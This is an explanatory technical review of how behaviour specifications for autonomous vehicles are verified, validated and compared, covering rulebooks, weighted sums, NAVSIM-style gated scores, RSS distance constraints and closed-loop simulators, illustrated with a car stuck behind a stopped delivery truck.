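# Testing and comparing behaviour specifications for autonomous vehicles

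## What a behaviour specification is and what testing one means

A behaviour specification states how an autonomous vehicle should drive, precisely enough to judge one way of driving or rank several. Ordinary traffic makes one necessary because the designers' goals can conflict. Suppose a delivery truck has stopped on a two-way street, blocking the only lane on its side, and an autonomous vehicle comes up behind it. The vehicle can stay in its lane and wait, which delays its passengers, or it can cross the lane line to pass, which puts it in the path of oncoming traffic for some seconds. The specification has to determine which is worse.

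The *ego vehicle* is the vehicle being judged, and its *planner* is the software that chooses its path and speed. A *scenario* consists of the street, the truck, the oncoming cars and their movements. A *trajectory* is a path as a function of time, and a *run* is one passage of the ego vehicle through a scenario (some papers call it a realization). A *rule* is one desired property of driving, such as staying in lane. Its *violation score* measures how badly a run breaks the rule, with zero meaning no violation.

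In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy worked through a case very similar to that of the truck. They wrote four rules for a car that meets an obstacle: do not stay stuck behind it, keep in lane, keep a minimum distance from it, and take a short path. They then computed paths round a stationary vehicle for the company's research car, a Renault Zoe. When lane keeping outranked distance, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer than the distance rule allowed. When the engineers swapped those two rules and changed nothing else, the car crossed the line and left enough room.

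Authors define the term differently. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) defines a behaviour specification as a consistent set of requirements on the manoeuvres that a vehicle may perform under given conditions. Censi and colleagues treat no outcome as inadmissible, because sometimes every available outcome is bad and the vehicle must still take the least bad one. If a list of permitted manoeuvres omits crossing the line, the vehicle behind the truck can only wait. With a ranking, crossing the line can still be compared with waiting endlessly, even though crossing is forbidden. Both count as behaviour specifications, since either can be used to judge a run.

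Engineers can test how a planner handles the truck in two ways. In an *open-loop* test, they run the planner on a recording of a real drive up to the truck and score the trajectory it produces for the next few seconds. The planner's output doesn't change the recording. In a *closed-loop* test, the ego vehicle follows the planner's chosen path, in a simulator or on a real road, and the planner then has to handle the resulting situation, so its actions affect what it encounters next. Waiting behind a truck looks sensible over almost any stretch of a few seconds, so it takes a closed-loop test to reveal a planner that is still waiting ten minutes later.

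### Where the rules come from and why they conflict

A car approaching the truck is subject to several kinds of rules at once. Traffic law governs when the car may cross the lane line. Safety requires distance from the truck, from anyone who may step out in front of it, and from oncoming cars. Comfort requires steering around the truck gently, and progress requires getting past it at all. Local custom determines how long the drivers behind will tolerate a car that waits. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) sorts such demands into safety, compliance, comfort and efficiency, and treats them as simultaneous constraints with no order of priority. It divides compliance into law and social norms. Codified law is largely testable, but courtesy and predictability are harder to formalise, and a vehicle that obeys the law while ignoring them creates hazards.

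These demands conflict partly because different people make them. Salem and colleagues point out that at a pedestrian crossing, passengers may expect the car to stop only if a collision is imminent, while pedestrians expect it to slow down early and respect their right of way. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) include passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents among the stakeholders, and expect the weight given to each to differ between manufacturers and between regions.

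The conflicts are also hard to find by reading the rules. "Stay in lane" and "reach the destination" are compatible until something like a stopped truck blocks the lane. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes two real cases. A Waymo vehicle swerved towards the oncoming side because a scooter rider had fallen into the road ahead, which put avoiding a collision above keeping the lane. A Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which put comfort above staying on the correct side of the road, a much harder ranking to defend. The number of possible conflicts grows with the number of rules. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production code and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including some as minor as "do not scare farm animals". They also thought that public debate and regulation, rather than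 engineers, should determine the priorities that affect safety and liability.

Developers already write down an *operating domain*, meaning the roads, weather and traffic conditions they intend a vehicle to drive in. But as Shinde and colleagues observe, this describes where the vehicle may drive without prescribing what it must do there. For example, an operating domain can include the street with the truck without specifying how the vehicle should respond to the truck.

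### Verification, validation and comparison

"Testing" here covers three tasks. *Verification* checks whether a vehicle or planner meets a given specification. *Validation* checks whether the specification requires the driving people want. *Comparison* determines which of two specifications is closer to the driving people want, and by how much.

*STADA* (2026), a method for generating simulated tests from formal driving rules, is a clear example of verification, because it tests whether a vehicle follows the rules and not whether the rules are right. Each rule has a precondition, which describes a situation, and a postcondition, which specifies the behaviour allowed in it. For an intersection, the precondition might be that other vehicles are already there when the ego vehicle approaches, and the postcondition that the ego vehicle yields to them. The simulator has to create this situation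 before it can test the rule, because a car alone at an intersection has nothing to yield to.

That omission can be serious. Suppose a team ranks lane keeping just below avoiding collisions and above progress. Under this specification, the best run behind the truck is to wait until the truck leaves, however long that takes. A planner that does this has zero violations of the top two rules, and no other planner can beat it. It could pass this test on ten thousand streets even if passengers found the wait unacceptable. Verification cannot find this fault because the fault is in the specification itself.

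Some published specifications have equally plain faults in the opposite direction. Knox and colleagues examined reward functions, which are formulas that award points for driving and that a learning algorithm then tries to maximise. For nine of them, they could estimate the total points for a car that stays parked and for one that sets off and crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave more points to the crash. The researchers then worked out how rare crashes had to be before each formula scored driving above staying parked. Even the strictest formula would score driving higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American of 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, to which road standards do not apply. A better learning algorithm would not fix these faults, because it would only maximise the same formula more effectively.

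Knox and colleagues also found that at least 13 of the 19 publications they surveyed rewarded habits that usually go with good driving instead of the outcomes that make it good. Some formulas added points for staying near the lane centre or subtracted them for overlapping the oncoming lane. This does no harm on most streets, but it penalises a car behind the truck for taking the only way forward.

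When a car misbehaves on the road, it can be hard to tell whether it failed to meet its specification or the specification itself was wrong. In December 2025 the robotaxi company Zoox recalled the driving software on 332 vehicles because some had crossed lane lines "unnecessarily" at or near intersections. Its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, lists 62 instances in a little over three months and no collisions from vehicles that stopped in front of oncoming traffic (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, 2025). One cause was mislabelled double-parked vehicles, which looks like a failure to meet the specification because the software misread the scene. Another was "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic", where two sensible rules conflicted. The filing blames the execution, but whether a car should cross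 a line at all to keep an intersection clear is a question for validation, and describing the crossings as made "unnecessarily" assumes an answer to it.

Chang and colleagues separate the tasks more clearly than most. Their specification is a *rulebook*, a set of rules with a priority order. They first validated it against a public dataset in which people had judged pairs of runs through the same scenario, and it agreed with the human verdict on 80.9% of pairs. They then took the rulebook as given and searched simulated scenarios for cases in which two driving agents broke it.

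In one disagreement, several pedestrians come close to the ego vehicle. The rulebook ranked keeping distance from them above driving predictably, so it favoured an evasive manoeuvre such as a lane change. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had moved close to it themselves. A planner that followed the rulebook perfectly would therefore have made a manoeuvre that most annotators disliked.

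Comparing specifications is harder still, because small differences between them can matter. Chang and colleagues tried two wordings of the rule about keeping to the correct side of the road, one requiring the car's whole outline to be on that side and the other only its centre point. A car that crosses the line slightly to get past the truck breaks the first version but satisfies the second. The looser wording changed the verdict on 69 pairs of runs and lowered agreement with people from 80.97% to 78.95%. But this percentage counts every disagreement equally, whether it concerns crossing the line by a few centimetres or a collision, so it gives a poor answer to the question "by how much?".

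In 2021, Knox and colleagues looked for research on measuring how well such a formula matches the interests of the people it affects, and found none. In their experience, designers commonly trained a driving system on each candidate formula and judged the result by eye.

### The problem as stated in 2021

The same gap gave rise to a dataset later that year. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, most of them at the autonomous-vehicle company Motional, wrote that "there is no consensus on how to best validate and compare behavior specifications". They added that different strategies were emerging, and named three:

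- In closed-loop simulation, a planner drives through simulated traffic and its choices affect what happens next, as in the public CARLA challenge and in nuPlan, a benchmark then under development.
- With metrics on large perception datasets (recordings of real traffic such as nuScenes), researchers calculate, for instance, how often a planned trajectory would overlap with the later positions of other vehicles.
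- With annotated preferences, people watch two runs through the same scenario and pick the more reasonable one, which is how Helou and colleagues built the dataset that Chang and colleagues later used.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls the evaluation of driving metrics an underexplored problem. A metric that scores driving is a behaviour specification, so the paper's survey of evaluation methods also applies to specifications. The survey found four methods across driving, robotics and neighbouring fields. Researchers check whether the metric gives a higher score to the action that people prefer, whether it separates reasonable behaviour from failures, or whether a metric computed in open loop agrees with closed-loop results. The fourth method is to use the metric to train or select a system and see how well that system performs in the real world.

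Sun and colleagues kept the two methods that rest directly on human judgement. They argued that deployment is often too costly and impractical for driving, and that the closed-loop metrics used as a reference may be imperfect. The truck case illustrates their objection to fixed rule scores, since a score that counts lane keeping in every situation penalises a driver who reasonably steers round an obstacle.

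### Why a planner benchmark does not settle the matter

Nobody has used the large public driving benchmarks to choose between behaviour specifications, because researchers built most of them to rank planners. Chang and colleagues note in their review that CommonRoad, nuPlan and NAVSIM weight objectives such as collision avoidance, clearance, progress and comfort and combine them into one number, and that the CARLA challenge also merges several metrics into a single score. Each benchmark applies the same score to every planner entered. That score is also a behaviour specification, and a planner's place on the leaderboard is no evidence that the score is a good one.

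To judge a specification, researchers also have to hold the scenarios and the planner fixed, vary the specification, and assess the resulting driving by a standard independent of the specifications being compared. If they use the benchmark's score as that standard, the specification that most resembles the score has an advantage. For example, a benchmark that heavily penalises leaving the lane would favour the car that waits indefinitely behind the truck.

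Test results also depend on the planner. When a car drives badly under a specification, the specification may be at fault, or the planner may have failed to follow it. Knox and colleagues met this problem in the reward papers. Most of the papers whose reward practices they studied closely did not report how well the trained system scored on its own formula, so readers could not tell how much of the blame for frequent collisions lay with a weak algorithm and how much with the formula. All eight teams that described their design process had also adjusted the formula by trial and error until their algorithm drove acceptably. A formula tuned this way suits one algorithm, so a comparison of two such formulas may mainly show which one suits the chosen planner better.

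Researchers can test a specification without a planner by checking whether it ranks finished runs the way people do. This requires at least two ways of driving through the same scenario, but a recording of real traffic contains only the one the driver took.

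## How specifications rank one way of driving above another

To rank two finished runs, a specification measures how badly each run breaks each rule and combines the measurements into a verdict. Designers mostly combine them in one of four forms. A weighted sum adds up the violations. A rulebook compares them in order of priority. A gated score multiplies a few basic checks by an average of everything else, and a hard constraint rejects any run that goes past a limit. The choice of form alone can decide the verdict. Given the same two runs, one form can rank waiting behind a stopped truck above passing it, while another ranks passing higher.

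### From a sentence to a violation score

A rule such as "obey the speed limit" does not specify what to measure. For a limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time a car spends above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess speed. They reject a score of 0 for a car that always stays below the limit and 1 for any other, because a car may have to break the limit for a good reason, and this score treats a brief excess like a long one. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision still scores better for slowing down.

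*Signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, offers a more systematic method. An STL formula compares quantities with limits and joins the comparisons with words such as "and", "not", "always" and "eventually". Each formula has a *robustness* value, which is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when it doesn't. Chang and colleagues set out how to calculate it:

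- For a single comparison, such as "the distance minus 2 metres is at least zero", the robustness is the quantity itself.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over a stretch of time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

A rule might be "always stay at least 2 metres from other vehicles". If a car's distance from a truck is 3.0, 2.2, 1.4 and 2.5 metres at four successive moments, subtracting 2 gives 1.0, 0.2, −0.6 and 0.5. Because the rule must always hold, the lowest value, −0.6, is the one that counts, and it is negative, so the car has broken the rule. Reversing the sign gives a violation score of 0.6, meaning that the car came 60 centimetres too close at its worst.

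Chang and colleagues wrote 14 of their 19 rules in STL and adjusted the automatic score where it was too coarse. Their score for leaving the road is the area of the car outside the drivable surface plus the squared distance from the road, because the area stops growing once the whole car is off the road. For staying near the lane centre, they summed the distance from the centreline over the whole run instead of using STL.

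The same sentence, such as "keep 2 metres away", can still produce different scores. The default score for keeping clear of other vehicles is the largest single shortfall, and an alternative adds up all the shortfalls. Suppose one car comes within 1.4 metres of the truck for a single moment, and another stays at 1.8 metres for five moments. The largest shortfall is 0.6 metres for the first car and 0.2 for the second, so the second ranks higher. The shortfalls add up to 0.6 for the first car and 1.0 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Switching from the largest shortfall to the sum changed only six verdicts on the Reasonable Crowd data, but the wording of the rule doesn't determine which score is right.

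STL could in principle combine the rules as well, but its "and" takes the smaller of two numbers, which means very little when one is in metres and the other in kilometres per hour. Chang and colleagues score each rule separately, so the scores still have to be combined somehow.

### Weighted sums

The simplest answer is to multiply each violation score by a weight and add the results:

cost = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

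Here r₁ to rₙ are the violation scores of a run and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. The run with the lower cost is better. Some designers reverse the sign and award points for good driving, as in many of the reward functions Knox and colleagues examined.

Suppose that passing the truck puts the car outside its lane for 5 seconds. Each of those seconds adds 10 penalty points, and each second of delay adds 1. Passing therefore adds 50 points, so waiting is better only if the truck leaves within 50 seconds. This is close to how a sensible driver behaves, and an engineer can make the car more patient by changing one number.

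The weights depend on the units, however. The lane-keeping rule of Chang and colleagues counts the time steps at which the car is outside its lane. During the pass, a simulator that records ten steps a second would count 50, and one that records two would count 10. Unless somebody changes the weight, the car in the first simulator will wait up to five times as long rather than pass.

A more serious objection, made by Chang and colleagues, is that the weights in existing benchmarks express relative importance to some extent but fail to capture explicit priorities. A large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty. If a collision carries a penalty of 100,000 points in the truck example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision adds 100 points on average. A planner that minimises the average penalty would accept that risk to avoid a wait of just over two and a half minutes. If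 the collision weight were higher, the planner would still accept the risk, but only to avoid a longer wait.

### Rulebooks

A rulebook replaces the weights with an order of priority. When the rules form a single line from most to least important, two runs are compared on the most important rule where their violation scores differ. The run with the lower score on that rule is better, regardless of their scores on less important rules.

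Censi and colleagues' definition also covers rules arranged in a *pre-order*, in which two rules may rank equally or have no ranking against each other. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that y breaks more badly than x does. If neither run is at least as good as the other, the two are *incomparable*.

Their example has four paths for a car that meets an obstacle, scored on the four rules described earlier:

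| Path | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: remains blocked by the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeezes past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
| c: crosses the lane line | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
| d: crosses the line and takes a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The engineers rank blockage highest and length lowest, and initially leave lane keeping and clearance unranked against each other. Path a ranks below all the others because it is worse on blockage. Path c beats d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. Path b cannot be ranked against c or d, because b is worse on clearance, c and d are worse on lane keeping, and no higher rule separates them. Putting lane keeping above clearance gives the order b, c, d, a from best to worst, while putting clearance above lane keeping gives c, d, b, a.

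Censi and colleagues regard incomparable pairs as useful because they leave developers free to choose where nobody has settled which option is better. But these pairs complicate validation. If people prefer b to c and a rulebook doesn't rank the two, their preference neither confirms nor contradicts the rulebook. A researcher calculating a percentage of agreement then has to supply a ranking or leave the pair out.

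The paper proves that developers can fill such gaps without changing any existing strict preference if they only rank two rules that had no order between them, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore fix a short list of safety rules and their order, and each manufacturer could add its own rules underneath without changing the strict preferences in the shared rulebook. Inserting a rule higher up could change them. Developers may use a weighted sum to merge rules of equal rank, so a rulebook can allow trade-offs within a level while forbidding them between levels.

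Splitting one rule into two can also change which behaviour ranks highest. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues made their car detect two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, both driving slowly towards it, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time. With a single collision rule, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down before the impact. The researchers then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault priority over avoiding collisions caused by others. This time the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, although the impact was faster. Checking whether people want this behaviour is part of validation.

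This explains why the car waits endlessly behind the stopped truck when lane keeping ranks above progress, because lane keeping decides the comparison before the delay is considered. If progress ranks above lane keeping, the car crosses the line to save even one second, unless a rule ranked above progress prevents it. The car will wait for a reasonable time and then pass only if someone writes that time into a rule. For example, if the rule "do not stay stuck for more than 30 seconds" ranks above lane keeping, crossing the line is better than waiting longer than 30 seconds.

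Strict priority also works badly when violations are measured finely. If lane centring outranks comfort and is scored by total distance from the centreline, two runs will almost never tie on it. A difference of a millimetre then decides the comparison, and comfort almost never counts. The effect would be worse if the top rule measured the probability of a collision. Nearly all driving carries some risk, so the best run would be to stay parked. Thresholds also help with this problem. The clearance rule in the Censi experiments gives a score of zero to every path beyond the required distance, so many paths tie and the lower rules decide between them.

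### Groups of rules and the error value

Long rulebooks are difficult to put in order. Chang and colleagues note that 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, including those that leave some pairs of rules unranked. Their *hierarchical rulebook* sorts the rules into seven groups, and every rule in a higher group outranks every rule in a lower one. From highest to lowest, the default order is safety-critical rules, road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, social interpretability (driving predictably), precautionary measures, progress, and passenger comfort. Under this order, the car waits behind the truck. For an ambulance on duty, Chang and colleagues suggest moving progress above road compliance, so that it would pass the truck on the wrong side of the road.

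A rulebook can rank two runs but doesn't give either of them a number, and a search for bad driving needs a number to measure its progress. Chang and colleagues use an *error value*, which is the sum of the weights of the rules a run breaks. Each rule has a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. In their example, four rules have weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1. A run that breaks the top rule, against collisions, and one of the bottom rules, about clearance on the right, has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9.

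The doubling makes breaking one rule count for more than breaking all the rules below it together, here 8 against 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The error value is therefore a weighted sum that reproduces the priorities, so the objection that weights cannot express priorities does not always hold. This works only because the error value treats each rule as either broken or kept, so touching another car's mirror adds 8, the same as hitting the car at full speed. Averaging over many runs also brings back trade-offs between rules, since one collision then counts the same as eight runs that each break only the clearance rule.

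### Gated scores

NAVSIM, a public benchmark built on recorded drives, combines multiplication with a weighted average. A planner produces a trajectory for the next four seconds, and the software scores it between 0 and 1. In the first version, which *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced, the score was

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

where C stands for comfort. PDMS is short for Predictive Driver Model Score, after the rule-based planner whose scoring function it adopts. The extended version, as Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe it and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive-JEPA*, write it out, is

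EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5(EP + TTC) + 2(LK + HC + EC)) / 16

| Sub-score | Use | Values | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | multiplied | 0, ½, 1 | hitting a static object (½) or a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist (0) |
| DAC, drivable area compliance | multiplied | 0, 1 | leaving the drivable area |
| DDC, driving direction compliance | multiplied | 0, ½, 1 | travelling in an oncoming lane outside intersections |
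| TLC, traffic light compliance | multiplied | 0, 1 | disobeying a traffic light |
| EP, ego progress | weight 5 | 0 to 1 | covering less of the route than a reference planner |
| TTC, time to collision | weight 5 | 0, 1 | coming within a set time of a collision if the car kept its speed and heading |
| LK, lane keeping | weight 2 | 0, 1 | staying more than 0.5 m from the centreline for 2 seconds |
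| HC, history comfort | weight 2 | 0, 1 | harsh acceleration or jerk, judged together with the recorded driver's last 1.5 seconds |
| EC, extended comfort | weight 2 | 0, 1 | a large change in acceleration or jerk from one plan to the next |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. If any of the four multiplied terms is 0, the whole score is 0. The terms in the average "allow compromise" (*Driving on Registers*, 2026), so more progress can make up for less comfort. Cao and colleagues chose multiplication because most sub-scores are either 0 or 1, and because a serious failure such as a collision should have a large effect on the result. But running a red light and hitting a cyclist both score 0, so the score cannot rank the available trajectories when all of them score 0.

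Two of the definitions, lane keeping and progress, matter for the truck. Lane keeping depends on a counter, which *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) gives in full. The score drops to 0 once the car has been too far from the centreline for 20 steps in a row, which is two seconds at ten steps a second. A car that returns after 1.9 seconds keeps its full lane-keeping score. The count pauses inside intersections. Progress is the distance the car covers along the route, divided by the distance that a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could safely cover in the same scene.

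Suppose the car nudges around the truck, leaving the centreline for more than two seconds without registering as travel in the oncoming lane. Then LK is 0, EP is 1 and everything else is 1, so

EPDMS = (5(1 + 1) + 2(0 + 1 + 1)) / 16 = 14/16 = 0.875

If the car waits, LK is 1 and only progress suffers:

EPDMS = (5(EP + 1) + 2 × 3) / 16 = (11 + 5 EP) / 16

Waiting therefore scores higher than the nudge when EP is above 0.6. A car still rolling towards the truck can reach that within four seconds. If PDM-Closed covers 20 metres and the car covers 13 before it stops, EP is 0.65 and waiting scores about 0.89. If the car is already standing still, EP is 0 and waiting scores 0.69, so the nudge wins. The preference reverses during the approach, though nothing about the truck has changed. It also depends on PDM-Closed, a third planner. If PDM-Closed would cover less than 5 metres, NAVSIM disregards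 low progress, so waiting loses no points for it.

Suppose the car has to pass in the oncoming lane. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the default limits for DDC, which is scored on how far the car travels in the oncoming lane within one second. The score is 1 below 2 metres, ½ from 2 to below 6 metres, and 0 at 6 metres or more.

| What the car does | Sub-scores below 1 | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| stands behind the truck | EP = 0 | 0.69 |
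| nudges past the truck | LK = 0 | 0.875 |
| passes with 2 to 6 m of oncoming travel in a second | LK = 0, DDC = ½ | 0.44 |
| passes with 6 m or more | LK = 0, DDC = 0 | 0 |

If passing the truck gives a DDC of 0, waiting scores higher, however little progress the waiting car makes. Standing still also scores higher if passing gives a DDC of ½. Because DDC is measured over one second, it acts as a speed limit in the oncoming lane. A car that passes the truck at less than 2 m/s, about the pace of a slow jog, loses no DDC points. A car that passes at 6 m/s (22 km/h) scores 0, even though it is exposed to oncoming traffic for at most a third as long.

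### The exemption for what the human driver did

Scores like these penalise ordinary good driving. *DriveCritic* (2025) applied EPDMS to the trained drivers in the NAVSIM recordings and found that, comfort aside, they lost points mainly on progress and lane keeping. In many of the low-scoring scenes, the driver had sensibly moved over within the lane or slowed down out of caution.

Cao and colleagues added an exemption to reduce such errors. If the recorded human driver scored 0 on a sub-score, the software gives the planner 1 on it, whatever the planner did. Their example, which is similar to the truck case, is a driver who briefly enters the opposite lane to get around a stationary obstacle. They acknowledge that the exemption may hide real failures, since human driving is not always safe.

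Under the exemption, whether waiting behind the truck can outscore nudging past it depends on what one human driver did. If that driver nudged past and scored 0 on lane keeping, the score for a planner's nudge rises from 0.875 to 1, and waiting can no longer score higher. If the driver waited, the score for the nudge stays at 0.875. The exemption is also very narrow. According to the documentation of the Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software, the human sub-score must be within a billionth of zero, and the exemption never applies to extended comfort.

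This has an odd result in the oncoming lane. If the recorded driver passed the truck at 7 m/s, the driver's DDC is 0, so the software doesn't penalize any planner for driving against the traffic in that scene, even one that stays on the wrong side much longer than the driver did. If the driver passed at 4 m/s, the driver's DDC is ½ and the exemption doesn't apply. A planner that copies this driver exactly scores 0.5, less than the 0.69 it would get for standing still.

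### Hard constraints

A hard constraint makes no attempt to rank acceptable runs. It sets limits and accepts a run x only if

g(x) ≤ 0 for every limit g

The best-known example in driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. It defines the distances a car must keep so that it does not cause a collision, assuming that other road users stay within stated bounds. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

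d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to react, and a is the most it might accelerate in that time. After that it brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than B. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

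Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres before it responds and reaches 21 m/s. The front car needs 400/16 = 25 metres to stop. If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 441/8 = 55.1 metres, so the required gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another 441/12 = 36.75 metres, and the required gap is 22 metres.

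Changing one assumption about the brakes therefore nearly doubles the required gap and determines whether a car following at 30 metres satisfies RSS. The guarantee holds only under the assumptions. Suppose the car keeps a gap of 22 metres because its designers assumed it could brake at 6 m/s², but on a wet road it can brake at only 4 m/s². If the front car brakes fully, the rear car hits it at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. Assuming weaker brakes avoids this, but the car then leaves a two-second gap, which other drivers in dense traffic may use to cut in.

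RSS doesn't rank waiting behind the truck above or below passing it. Waiting at a short distance satisfies RSS, and so does passing when the oncoming traffic is far enough away. A constraint on lane crossing would decide between them by forbidding the pass. Designers can also turn the RSS distance into a graded rule in a rulebook, with the shortfall from d as the violation score. This lets them compare two runs that are both too close, but the distance is no longer an absolute limit.

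### What each form makes easy and hard

| Form | Explaining a verdict | Trade-offs of degree | Guarantees | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | hard, because many terms contribute | easy, because each weight is a price | weak, because enough small gains outweigh a serious violation | many weights, each tied to a unit |
| Rulebook | easy, because one rule usually decides | hard without a threshold inside a rule | lower rules never override higher ones | an order and some thresholds |
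| Gated score | easy if a gate closes, otherwise like a weighted sum | possible only inside the average | a failed gate gives zero, but all zeros tie | weights, thresholds and the choice of gates |
| Hard constraint | easy, because a run passes or fails a stated limit | none | the strongest, if the assumptions hold | few numbers, with large effects |

The rulebook's advantage in explaining its verdicts is smaller than it looks. When Chang and colleagues changed how they sorted nearby vehicles into those ahead of the car and those beside it, only 23 verdicts on the Reasonable Crowd pairs changed, but the rule that decided the verdict changed 251 times. An engineer who uses the deciding rule to explain a verdict may therefore be seeing the effect of a minor choice in the wording.

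Priorities make it safer to learn parts of a specification from data. Censi and colleagues suggest learning numbers such as the clearance threshold from local driving, and argue that if the safety rules have the highest priority, even deliberately misleading data could not compromise safety. This protects only what the top rules measure. Chang and colleagues tune their thresholds to match human preferences, working down from the top rule because the higher rules settle most comparisons. Another approach uses an AI model to switch individual rules on or off to suit the scene.

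Changing the weights can alter which of two manoeuvres scores higher even when the order of a leaderboard stays the same. *NAVSIM* took its weights from PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan challenge and called them robust, since giving all the sub-scores equal weight left the top three entries of its own challenge in the same order. That check concerned PDMS, which has no lane-keeping term. If the five averaged terms of EPDMS had equal weights, nudging around the truck would score 0.8 and waiting would score (4 + EP)/5, which is never lower. *WAM-Flow* (2025) prints the formula with a weight of 5 each for lane keeping and extended comfort and a divisor of 22. This may be only a misprint, but a scorer built from that formula would also never rank going around the truck above waiting.

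## Closed-loop simulation

A closed-loop simulator can produce finished runs to rank, including ones that no recording contains. For example, a car might pull out to pass the truck and have nowhere to go when an oncoming car appears.

### One test, step by step

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, describe such a test in detail. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. They used Waymax, a simulator that starts from traffic scenes Waymo recorded on real roads. A run lasts about 18.7 seconds and advances a tenth of a second at a time:

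1. The simulator loads the map, the traffic lights and the starting position and speed of every road user.
2. The planner receives the exact positions of the other road users. This one tracks three of them and assumes that each will keep its current speed and direction.
3. The planner works out a trajectory for the next three seconds.
4. The ego vehicle carries out only the first tenth of a second of that plan. A simple model of a car's motion, with limits on acceleration and steering, determines where it ends up.
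5. The other vehicles respond. Each follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference in their speeds.
6. The scoring software checks the new situation against 25 rules.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat about 187 times. For each rule, the software then reports the percentage of time steps without a violation.

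Step 5 makes the traffic reactive. Non-reactive vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so if the ego vehicle pulls out to pass the truck when the recorded driver did not, an oncoming car will drive into it without braking.

### Where the simulated world comes from

CARLA and MetaDrive build their worlds with game-engine technology, so engineers can stage any situation they can describe. CARLA also simulates the sensors. On its public leaderboard, a driving system can use up to eight cameras, two laser scanners and four radars. The system receives its route as a list of points, sometimes hundreds of metres apart, with commands such as "turn left at the intersection". The leaderboard's rules ban any system that reads the true positions of other road users from the simulator. Chang and colleagues tested their two driving agents in MetaDrive.

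nuPlan and Waymax start from recorded traffic instead. The street layout and the opening positions are real, and the planner usually receives a list of objects rather than camera images. But once the ego vehicle departs from the recorded path, the simulator has to supply behaviour that nobody recorded.

AlpaSim supplies the missing images through neural rendering, in which a neural network generates realistic camera views of a scene. This allows a system that drives from cameras to be tested in closed loop. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, present AlpaSim as part of a move beyond game engines.

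A list of objects is often a better input than simulated sensor data for comparing specifications. A car that mistakes a parked truck for slow traffic will wait behind it under almost any specification, so the test reveals a fault in perception rather than a difference between specifications. Simulated sensors are more useful for testing whether a complete vehicle meets its specification.

### What the public scores reward

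The CARLA leaderboard multiplies the percentage of the route a car completes by a penalty factor P. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current formula, which took effect in March 2025:

P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

Here n is the number of infractions of each kind and c is the coefficient for that kind. In the earlier version, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets out, each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor. For a single infraction, the two versions give almost the same result:

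| Infraction | Coefficient in 2.1 | P after one, 2.1 | P after one, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hitting a pedestrian | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| hitting a vehicle | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| hitting a static object | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| running a red light | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

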